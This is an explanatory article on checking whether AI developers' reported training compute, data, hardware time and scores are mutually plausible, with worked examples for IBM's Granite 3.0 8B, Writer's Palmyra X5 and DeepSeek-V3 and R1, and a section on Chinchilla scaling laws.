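# Checking whether an AI model's results are plausible for the training compute and data its developer reports

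## What developers report about training compute and why a report might be false

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of large models sometimes publish this number, along with the model's size, the amount of text it learned from and its test scores. Outsiders can rarely watch a training run or see its records, so they take most of these figures on trust. A plausibility check tests whether the figures a developer reports for a model's results, size, data and compute could all be true together.

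Forecasters extrapolate from reported compute, and regulators have begun to use it to sort models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available first filter for models that deserve oversight because it roughly tracks capability, takes little effort to calculate, and is known to developers before release. Such a filter depends on developers reporting their compute accurately.

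### The quantities, in one small model

Granite 3.0 8B, a language model that IBM released in 2024, is a convenient example because IBM published nearly everything about its training. IBM gave the figures to researchers who score AI developers on openness, and the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) reproduces its answers.

Granite was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Granite has 8 billion parameters and uses all of them to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and these are called its active parameters.

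During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. Loss is the model's average error on text held out from training. It is calculated as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token one chance in eight would have a loss of about 2.08, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Customers hear more about benchmark scores, which are usually the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test.

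Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, a measure of speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for a large public database of AI models, puts typical utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, at 30–50% for big training runs. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Granite took 832,102 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer H100 chips, at a throughput that IBM measured as 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU-hour. Multiplying these two figures gives IBM's reported training compute of 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP.

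### How a false figure could show

The number of parameters and training tokens also gives an estimate of total training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the model's prediction and four to work out the correction. For Granite, that is 6 × 8 billion parameters × 12 trillion tokens, or 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, within 2% of the total IBM reported. If IBM had reported only 3 trillion tokens, the two totals would have differed by a factor of nearly four.

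IBM also reported 757 megawatt-hours of energy, 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 2.1 million litres of water and about $2 million for the final run. These figures do not confirm the reported GPU-hours, because each was calculated by multiplying those GPU-hours by a constant. They would agree with each other even if the GPU-hours were wrong. IBM also says that it used 768 chips over 120 days, which makes about 2.2 million GPU-hours, 2.7 times the reported 832,102. The reported total would keep 768 chips busy for only 45 days. A likely explanation is that the chips spent the remaining time paused or working on sister models, but IBM does not explain the difference.

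A developer who wants to mislead can do this arithmetic too. Suppose a company trains on 24 trillion tokens but reports 12 trillion, and halves its reported GPU-hours to match. The figures would be consistent, but the model would perform better than others with the same reported data and compute. This is weaker evidence of a false report than inconsistent figures, since models trained with equal compute also differ for honest reasons. Size is harder to fake if the developer releases the model's weights, because anyone can then count the parameters, but the number of tokens and GPU-hours can't be checked this way.

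### Motives for a false report

The most obvious motive for under-reporting compute is legal. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. A company that slightly exceeded this threshold therefore has a reason to report a total below it.

A developer might also underreport compute to improve its reputation. If it matches its rivals with a fraction of their compute, it looks clever and its methods look valuable. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that developers can make a model seem cheap by narrowing what they count. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of the stronger model it learned from. Export controls could also be a motive, at least in principle,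 because a company that trained on chips it was not allowed to buy would want to report a total that its legal chips could have produced.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from being open about training data. They offer this as a reason developers withhold information, but the lawsuits would give developers just as much reason to understate the data they used.

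Over-reporting is discussed less than under-reporting. A developer might exaggerate its training compute because investors may see a very large training run as a sign of ambition and access to chips, especially before there is a product to judge. A government that allocated subsidies or computing time by scale would give developers a similar reason to exaggerate. Both motives are inferred from the incentives. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, point out that the disclosures US states now require can be compared with what a company tells investors and customers. A developer that gives a low figure to one audience and a high figure to another therefore risks having the discrepancy noticed.

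A developer may also misreport the score. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that a race between developers may tempt them to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. An inflated score and an understated compute total look the same from outside, because either makes the model seem too good for its reported training.

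### Honest errors and accounting boundaries

A mismatch can also come from a mistake. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count two, so a careless comparison is off by a factor of two. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers said they trained it for a week on a single chip but didn't state the arithmetic precision. That omission alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI's 90% confidence range extends a factor of three either way for entries it labels "confident" and a factor of 31 for those it labels "speculative". A twofold gap between a developer's total and an outsider's estimate is therefore weak evidence that the report is false.

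Other mismatches involve no error at all. An accounting boundary is the line between the work that counts towards a model's total and the work that does not, and developers draw it in different places. Heim and Koessler note that no standard method of measurement exists. IBM's own figures give several true totals for what most people would call one project:

| What the total covers | FLOP | Multiple of the final run |
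|---|---|---|
| Final training run of Granite 3.0 8B | 5.66 × 10²³ | 1 |
| The same model with its share of data processing, searches for good training settings, and post-training | about 3.0 × 10²⁴ | about 5 |
| The whole Granite 3.0 family, experiments included | 5.30 × 10²⁴ | about 9 |
| The same, plus the training of the models that wrote its synthetic data | unpublished | more than 9 |

The 3.0 × 10²⁴ figure is converted from dollars, using the $10 million that IBM gives as the full cost of the 8B model and its price of $2.25 per GPU-hour. The spread is wider in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, where the business-software company Writer gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final run of its Palmyra X5 model and 3 × 10²⁵, 25 times as much, when experiments and abandoned runs are included. Only the larger figure is above the EU's threshold.

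The right total depends on the purpose, and specialists disagree about what to include. Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the compute they use, including compute for abandoned runs, producing training data, and training any "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learns from. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches, an exclusion they regard as a loophole.

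Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on the bulk of the text. Their first reason is that researchers fitted the formulas for predicting performance to pre-training compute. Their second is that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to that compute, and 14% in the largest case they had seen. The first reason still holds for a plausibility check, because the compute entered into a formula must be measured in the same way as the compute it was fitted to. The second is much weaker now, since IBM estimates that post-training and its experiments cost $2 million, as much as the final pre-training run.

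Reused models cause the largest gaps between counting conventions. Casper and colleagues exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, partly because nobody can reliably trace how much compute went into making them. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pre-trained base model. Suppose a second company downloads Granite and fine-tunes it with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of the original run. The company could truthfully report 6 × 10²¹ FLOP under the first convention or about 100 times that under the second.

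To prevent abuse, Casper and colleagues say regulators may wish to count the compute used to make an open resource if the same developer released it recently, for example within six months before the new project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave that model's compute out of its total. The rule could matter for Granite, since IBM generated synthetic data partly with other firms' open models and partly with two of its own older Granite models.

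As a practical remedy, they propose an itemised report that an auditor can go through, with a reason for each estimate and exemption. This would help a plausibility check a good deal, because an outsider could remove items until two developers' totals covered the same work before asking whether either total looks too low.

### How much outsiders can verify now

Two recent audits suggest that outsiders can verify very little of what developers report. In 2026, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and used a six-field reproducibility rubric to grade whether an outsider could validate each one using only the information released with it. Only about 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the setting in which the developer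 had run the test. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the count is small enough that even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The claims also concern performance, safety and reliability in general, so the audit is only indirect evidence about compute, but it is relevant to the scores that a plausibility check compares with the reported compute and data.

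Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a less strict standard. It examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards (the fact sheets that developers post with a model) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. It found good support for 38.1% of the claims and none for 20.1%. Safety claims did worst, with good support for 26.3% and none for 28.1%.

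The best source for compute itself is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition dates from December 2025. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, nine of them about compute: the compute of the final run, the compute including experiments, training time, hardware, provider, energy, carbon, water, and how the company divides compute among its teams. On average, companies earned 26% of these nine points. IBM and Writer earned all nine, DeepSeek four, AI21 Labs and Meta two each, and Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI one each. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned none.

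Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of the final run. Wan and colleagues add that developers say least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. Disclosure also declined. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but withheld the figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year.

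When a developer doesn't report training compute, an outsider can sometimes still estimate it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed the size of their training data and released their models' weights, so an outsider can multiply parameters by tokens. Scores are harder to check, because none of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Public agencies can't easily fill the gap, because checking whether data disclosures are accurate is technically difficult and probably beyond the expertise of existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

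The index also measures disclosure rather than accuracy. Writer received full marks for compute, although its figures are hard to reconcile. It calculated 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 50 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and separately reported 340,000 GPU-hours. Dividing the FLOP by the GPU-hours gives about 980 trillion FLOP/s per chip. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s and an A100 at 312 trillion. Writer describes the cluster as a mixture of the two in one answer and as 512 H100s in another.

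The reported spending is also odd. Writer told the index team that it spent about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development. Wan and colleagues take the $6 million to be for the final run, which would mean the experiments used 24 times as much compute as that run for a quarter of the price. None of this proves that the report is false. H100s have roughly double the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so if Writer used it, utilisation would come down to a believable 50%. Someone may also have estimated the GPU-hours badly. Writer could settle much of this by stating the number format and how many of the chips were A100s.

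## Checking the reported figures against each other

The Granite example compared two estimates of training compute, one from the model's size and data and the other from the time its chips ran. An outsider can calculate both with simple formulas for any model whose developer reports enough figures.

### Operations per token

A language model consists mostly of large tables of parameters called weight matrices. To process a token, the computer turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this process, called a forward pass, takes two operations per parameter.

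The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. At each matrix it performs two multiplications, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on that matrix's parameters, so that the program can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the numbers that entered the matrix, which the program needs to repeat the process one layer earlier. That makes four more operations per parameter, and six in all:

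training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. When a developer trains on the same data more than once, Epoch AI therefore multiplies the dataset's token count by the number of passes.

For a mixture-of-experts model, *N* is the number of active parameters. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, explains that the parameters a token skips add almost nothing to the arithmetic, although they still take up memory. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Putting the larger number into the formula would overestimate its compute by a factor of 18.

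The formula is approximate because it leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The cost of those comparisons depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of parameters. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, give fuller counts for four models reading 4,096 tokens at a time:

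| Model | Active parameters (billion) | 6 × parameters (billion FLOP per token) | Fuller count (billion FLOP per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 | 126 | 155 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 222 | 250 |
| Qwen 72B | 72 | 432 | 394 |
| Llama 405B | 405 | 2,430 | 2,448 |

The simple formula is 19% too low for DeepSeek-V2 and 10% too high for Qwen. Leaving out attention can't explain the Qwen result, and the paper doesn't give the cause. Errors of this size are small compared with the other uncertainties in a plausibility check.

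### Operations per chip

The second estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, from its training time. OpenAI trained it for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, which have a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s each, but didn't state the utilisation. Assuming 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and assuming 50% would give 1.35 × 10²². Because the result depends on this assumption, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

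When a developer reports parameters, tokens and chip time together, nobody has to guess the utilisation. An outsider can set the two estimates equal and solve for it:

utilisation = 6 × *N* × *D* ÷ (GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed)

The peak speed must match both the chip and the number format, since confusing 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic doubles or halves the answer.

### Energy as a third estimate

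Electricity use is another way to estimate the chip time. To estimate a training cluster's power draw, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the rated power of each, then by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. The 1.82 comes from an Nvidia server that draws 10.2 kilowatts and holds eight 700-watt H100s. This gives about 1.38 kilowatts per H100.

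Dividing a developer's reported energy use by 1.38 kilowatts per GPU gives an estimate of its GPU-hours, which can be used in the hardware formula. For IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, 757 megawatt-hours gives about 550,000 GPU-hours, a third fewer than the 832,102 IBM reported. IBM's figures imply only 0.91 kilowatts per GPU, which is believable because GPUs often draw less than their rated power. Two reasonable assumptions about power can therefore differ by a factor of 1.5.

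The energy estimate is therefore the least precise of the three. It is most useful when someone other than the developer has measured the electricity. At full rated power, DeepSeek-V3's reported cluster of 2,048 chips would have used roughly 3.7 gigawatt-hours over 54 days, a figure that an outsider could check against a meter reading.

### Impossible results and unusual ones

No chip can exceed its peak speed, so if the calculated utilisation is above 100%, at least one input must be wrong, although the mistake may be the outsider's. Writer's figures for Palmyra X5 imply a utilisation close to 100%.

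A utilisation outside the usual 30–50% is unusual, but it doesn't prove that the reported figures are wrong. Low values have many innocent causes, above all chips waiting for data from other chips. Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to this because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that in models such as DeepSeek-V3 this traffic can take up to 60% of training time if engineers don't optimise it. Even in Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication accounted for under half of DeepSeek-V3's running time, compared with about 70% for the dense Llama 3 405B. A high value might reflect very good engineering, but it would also result if the developer hid some of its chip time.

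These limits determine how large a false statement must be before it can be detected from the arithmetic. Suppose a run achieved 40% utilisation, and the developer reports the right number of tokens but too few GPU-hours. Understating the hours by a factor of 1.25 raises the calculated utilisation to 50%, the top of the usual range. Utilisation exceeds 100%, which is impossible, only if the hours are understated by a factor of more than 2.5. Understating only the tokens lowers the calculated utilisation, so it never produces an impossible result. For example, understating them by a factor of 1.33 gives 30%.

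### DeepSeek-V3 worked in full

DeepSeek reported enough to calculate all of this for DeepSeek-V3. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes the main passage of DeepSeek's technical report. According to that passage, each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048, and pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours in total. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

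The operation count is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip time is 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds per hour, or 9.59 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the operation count by the chip time gives 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export controls. It does the arithmetic used in AI training as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Nvidia sold it as SXM modules, which sit directly on the server's board, and as slower PCIe cards. The table compares 343 trillion FLOP/s with several possible peaks and includes Nvidia's older A100 for contrast.

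| Chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H800 SXM, 16-bit | 989 | 35% |
| H800 SXM, 8-bit | about 1,980 | 17% |
| H800 PCIe, 8-bit | about 1,500 | 23% |
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 110% |

The last row shows that the check can fail. If DeepSeek had reported the same hours on A100s, its figures would have been impossible.

The first two rows apply because Zhao and colleagues state that DeepSeek uses the SXM form. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits and the rest at higher precision, so neither peak is exactly right. Engineers often measure against the 16-bit peak anyway, and 35% is ordinary by that measure. The 17% utilisation against the 8-bit peak looks low, but this doesn't suggest unreported chip time, which would make utilisation look too high.

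The later paper also gives a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, and the reported GPU-hours amount to 54.2 days on the same cluster. The paper's measured speed of 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip is higher than the 343 trillion calculated from 222 billion operations per token, but using the fuller count of 250 billion raises the calculated speed to 386 trillion. The paper gives two utilisations for the same run, 38.94% and 43.73%. The higher one includes comparisons between a token and later tokens, which the model doesn't use but some engineers count by convention.

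The paper reports that each training step took 19.926 seconds, which at the stated daily speed means about 62.9 million tokens per step. Divided into sequences of 4,096 tokens, this comes to 15,360 sequences, or exactly 15 × 1,024. Engineers often choose batch sizes of this kind, and someone who invented the step time and the daily speed separately would be unlikely to arrive at one. However, this check would not catch someone who calculated both figures from the same false starting point, because the resulting batch size would still look right.

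### What outsiders can confirm about DeepSeek-V3

These speeds and times all come from DeepSeek, but outsiders can check the model's size because DeepSeek released the weights. In *An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture*, the engineer ezyang checked a parameter count against the published files and got 671,026,419,200, with 36,625,618,432 active for each token. The active count leaves out the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, because looking up values in it requires no multiplication. Using the exact active count changes the compute estimate by 1%.

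Outsiders can also check whether the implied training speed is attainable. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that Nvidia's engineers trained a model with DeepSeek-V3's design on 1,024 H100s and reached 1,412 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's figures imply 1,543, which is 9% faster, on chips with slower connections. At Nvidia's speed, DeepSeek's run would have taken 2.91 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's claim is therefore impressive but close to what another expert team achieved.

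This comparison is stricter than the 100% limit. If DeepSeek had reported 1.3 million GPU-hours for the same tokens, utilisation would have been about 70% of the 16-bit peak, which is theoretically possible. But it would have meant running more than twice as fast as Nvidia's engineers did on better-connected chips. More such comparisons should become available, since ezyang notes in *DeepSeek-V3* that the industry benchmark MLPerf has added the model to its tests of training speed.

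The benchmark shows that 2.664 million GPU-hours could have been enough, but the run may still have been slower, and used more GPU-hours, than DeepSeek reported.

### The doubts about DeepSeek's figures

The reported figures attracted little public attention until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and technology shares fell sharply. The trade publication The Next Platform, in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, suspected that the numbers were somewhat exaggerated. Others thought the model performed too well for its compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the obvious comparison, took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's full training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes this comparison, adds that Llama performed no better despite using superior chips, and mentions doubts about whether DeepSeek's numbers are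 reliable.

The gap in GPU-hours is not suspicious in itself. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, about 15 trillion tokens according to Willison's *DeepSeek v3*, but Llama uses 11 times as many parameters for each token. The same calculation gives Llama about 328 trillion FLOP/s per chip, close enough to DeepSeek's 343 trillion to be plausible. This arithmetic does not explain how a model trained with so much less compute could score so well.

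Epoch AI replied to the sceptics in its newsletter soon after R1 appeared. It found under-reporting implausible. It thought the GPU-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and wondered why the run had cost so much. It estimated 23% utilisation, assuming PCIe chips. The same method would give 17% for the SXM chips that DeepSeek later described, which strengthens the case against under-reporting.

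Its answer was network traffic, which it estimated from the design. Each token is sent to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, and each transfer carries 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 10²⁰ bytes. If all of it crossed the network between servers at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, the 2,048 chips would need more than 11 days to send it. Returning the results and repeating the exchange in the backward pass could make the total longer than the whole run.

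DeepSeek therefore had to cut the traffic or keep the chips calculating during transfers, and Zhao and colleagues describe how it did both. The model sends each token to experts on at most four servers, so the data crosses the network at most four times instead of eight. Sending it in 8-bit form halves the volume again. By Epoch AI's method, those two changes reduce the 11 days to under three. The chips also continue calculating while data is in transit. These details make a 54-day run believable without relying on the totals DeepSeek reported.

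### A large fleet and a cheap run

A separate doubt concerned how many chips DeepSeek owned. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It estimated the cost of the servers at around $1.6 billion. Many readers compared this with the roughly $6 million reported for DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that one of the numbers had to be false.

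But the two numbers measure different things. DeepSeek calculated its cost by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, and the total also includes some later training. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million GPU-hours in a year, so the reported training would have used about 0.6% of a year's supply. Patel and colleagues themselves say that DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and that they are spread across several places and also used for trading, experiments and serving customers. They object to treating $6 million as the cost of developing the model, since it omits research and the expense of owning the hardware.

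DeepSeek had stated the same exclusion. Interconnects quotes it as saying that the cost covers only the official training run, not earlier research or trial experiments. Interconnects guesses that experiments for pre-training took two to four times the reported compute. Even at four times, the experiments and final training together would have used about 3% of the compute that 50,000 chips can supply in a year.

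The size of DeepSeek's fleet limits how much computing it could have left out of its report. With only 2,048 chips, it could have used at most 18 million GPU-hours in a year, and a true total much larger than the reported one would have taken many months. With the 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis estimates, it could have run a much larger job in the same time. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain in its public text how it arrived at that number. If the estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek could have reported a false total, but the estimate isn't evidence that it did.

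The arithmetic also can't show whether DeepSeek used forbidden chips. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, reports that US officials believed DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the export controls took effect, while Nvidia said the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both chips have the same 16-bit peak speed, so the calculated utilisation would be the same for either.

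### A false alarm over R1

In September 2025, *Nature* published a paper on R1 with DeepSeek's first figures for the model's training cost. CTV News reported a cost of $294,000 and a training time totalling 80 hours on 512 H800s. That is 40,960 GPU-hours, which would cost about $82,000 at DeepSeek's usual assumption of $2 an hour, so the reported cost is 3.6 times the calculated one.

The supplement to the paper resolves it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three items:

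| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing example answers for further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero ran for about 198 hours on the same 512 chips, which comes to 101,376 GPU-hours. The 80 hours in the news report covered only the last stage, and the $294,000 covered all three. The supplement contains a small error, since it gives 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours.

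The total still omits some costs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. The supplement also says that DeepSeek used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model, but its table has no entry for those experiments.

R1 is also a rare case in which outsiders made a prediction before the developer disclosed its figure. In January, Epoch AI estimated that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek left the compute out of its original R1 paper because the number would have shown that it had more chips than it admitted. The figure DeepSeek later disclosed was smaller than outsiders had expected, and less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate.

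The running time helps explain the gap. Epoch AI had estimated that R1-Zero's training took about 8,000 rounds, with answers of around 4,000 tokens in each. At 50 tokens per second, that takes seven to eight days, regardless of how many answers the chips write in parallel. DeepSeek later reported 198 hours, a little over eight days. Epoch AI had the duration almost right, but it had considered a cluster of 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek reported using 512. Epoch AI had also warned that its greatest uncertainty was the number of answers per round, and fewer answers would need fewer chips. The disclosed duration is therefore better supported than the disclosed number of chips, for which the only evidence is DeepSeek's own statement.

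### An error of a factor of 1,000

Some errors appear after the developer has reported the correct figures. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a project on automatically checking AI-written research reports, describes a report that said DeepSeek-V3 had taken "2,788M" GPU-hours to train and cost about $5.6 million. The correct number is 2.788M GPU-hours, so replacing the decimal point with a comma had multiplied it by 1,000. The automated checker caught the mistake, but a human annotator marked the statement as correct.

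Simple division would also have caught this error. The false total implies that 2,048 chips ran for 155 years, that a GPU-hour cost a fifth of a cent, and that utilisation was 0.03%. The check works best on errors like this one, where a single number is enormously wrong and whoever made the error didn't adjust the others to match.

### Two false numbers would be enough

DeepSeek could have passed all of these checks with a false report by halving both the number of training tokens and the length of the run. If it had really trained DeepSeek-V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens for 108 days, it could have reported half of each and still reported the number of chips, model size, tokens processed per day, time per step and utilisation accurately, because none of those depends on how long the run lasted.

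There is no evidence that DeepSeek did this. But the agreement between its figures isn't evidence against it either, because carefully chosen false figures can be as consistent as true ones. The number of tokens and the length of the run remain unconfirmed, and any sign of an understatement would have to come from the model's performance.

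## What controlled training experiments predict

A model's performance can be evidence that its developer understated the training compute or data only if an outsider knows how well a model of a given size should do after training on a given amount of text. The most direct way to find out is to train many models by the same method, varying only their size and the amount of data.

### How researchers obtain a scaling law

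A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that training many large models to find the best combination of size and data would cost too much, so developers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it.

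The best-known law comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models, with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The law is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that they trained to test their conclusions:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* and *D* are parameters and tokens, as before, and the other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the measured losses. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because the next word is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. These two terms shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow, respectively.

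No direct calculation gives the best constants. A program starts from many different guesses and adjusts each one in small steps until the formula stops getting closer to the data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did this for 240 of DeepMind's runs and got:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 2.084. This is the sum of a constant (1.817), a term for model size (0.182) and a term for the amount of training data (0.085). The data term is only 4% of the total.

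### A tenfold understatement

Suppose a developer reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens but actually used 10 trillion. The developer has left out nine-tenths of the training compute. The extra data lowers the data term from 0.085 to 0.037 and the predicted loss from 2.084 to 2.035, or about 2%. The model then typically gives the correct next token a 13.1% chance instead of 12.4%.

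Doubling the training data lowers the predicted loss by less as the dataset grows. Going from 1 trillion tokens to 2 trillion lowers it by 0.019, but going from 10 trillion to 20 trillion lowers it by only 0.008. The data term doesn't depend on the model's size, so it can also be used for a rough estimate for DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek had trained on 29.6 trillion tokens and reported 14.8 trillion, the loss would be about 0.007 lower than predicted for 14.8 trillion.

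A checker who knows the loss and the size can rearrange the formula to estimate the data:

*D* = (*B* / (loss − *E* − *A*/*N*^α))^(1/β)

The inner brackets hold what remains of the loss after subtracting two much larger numbers, so a small percentage error in the loss becomes a large percentage error in the remainder. The outer exponent, 1/β, is about 2.7, which magnifies the error again. The table shows how the estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model changes if the loss is wrong by 0.01, or half a percent.

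| True training data | Estimate if the loss is 0.01 too high | Estimate if the loss is 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.74 trillion | 1.41 trillion |
| 10 trillion tokens | 5.2 trillion | 23.9 trillion |

At 10 trillion tokens, the estimate could be off by a factor of about two in either direction. The tenfold understatement would still be detectable, because even the low end of that range is five times what the developer reported, but a twofold understatement could easily go unnoticed.

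### Telling size from data

The loss alone can't show whether a model is large or has seen a lot of text. According to the refitted formula, all of these models would have a loss of 2.035:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| 10 billion | 2.9 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 17 billion | 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 40 billion | 0.4 trillion | 9.5 × 10²² |

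A developer that trained the first model could claim to have trained the third, and so report a quarter of the compute it used. Publishing the weights would reveal the model's true size, leaving only one unknown in the formula.

Even without the weights, the loss gives a lower limit on compute. Under the refitted formula, no combination of model size and data reaches a loss of 2.035 with less than about 9 × 10²² FLOP. A developer that reported that loss with half as much compute would be claiming a more efficient method than DeepMind's. That may be true, since training methods have improved since 2022.

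### A plausibility check on the Chinchilla paper

Besiroglu and colleagues set out to reproduce DeepMind's published scaling law, not to produce better constants, and their work became a check on the law's plausibility.

They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they took it from a chart in the paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five with unusually high losses, all from models trained on very little text for their size.

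The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss for its compute. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's two other analysis methods also supported a ratio of about 20.

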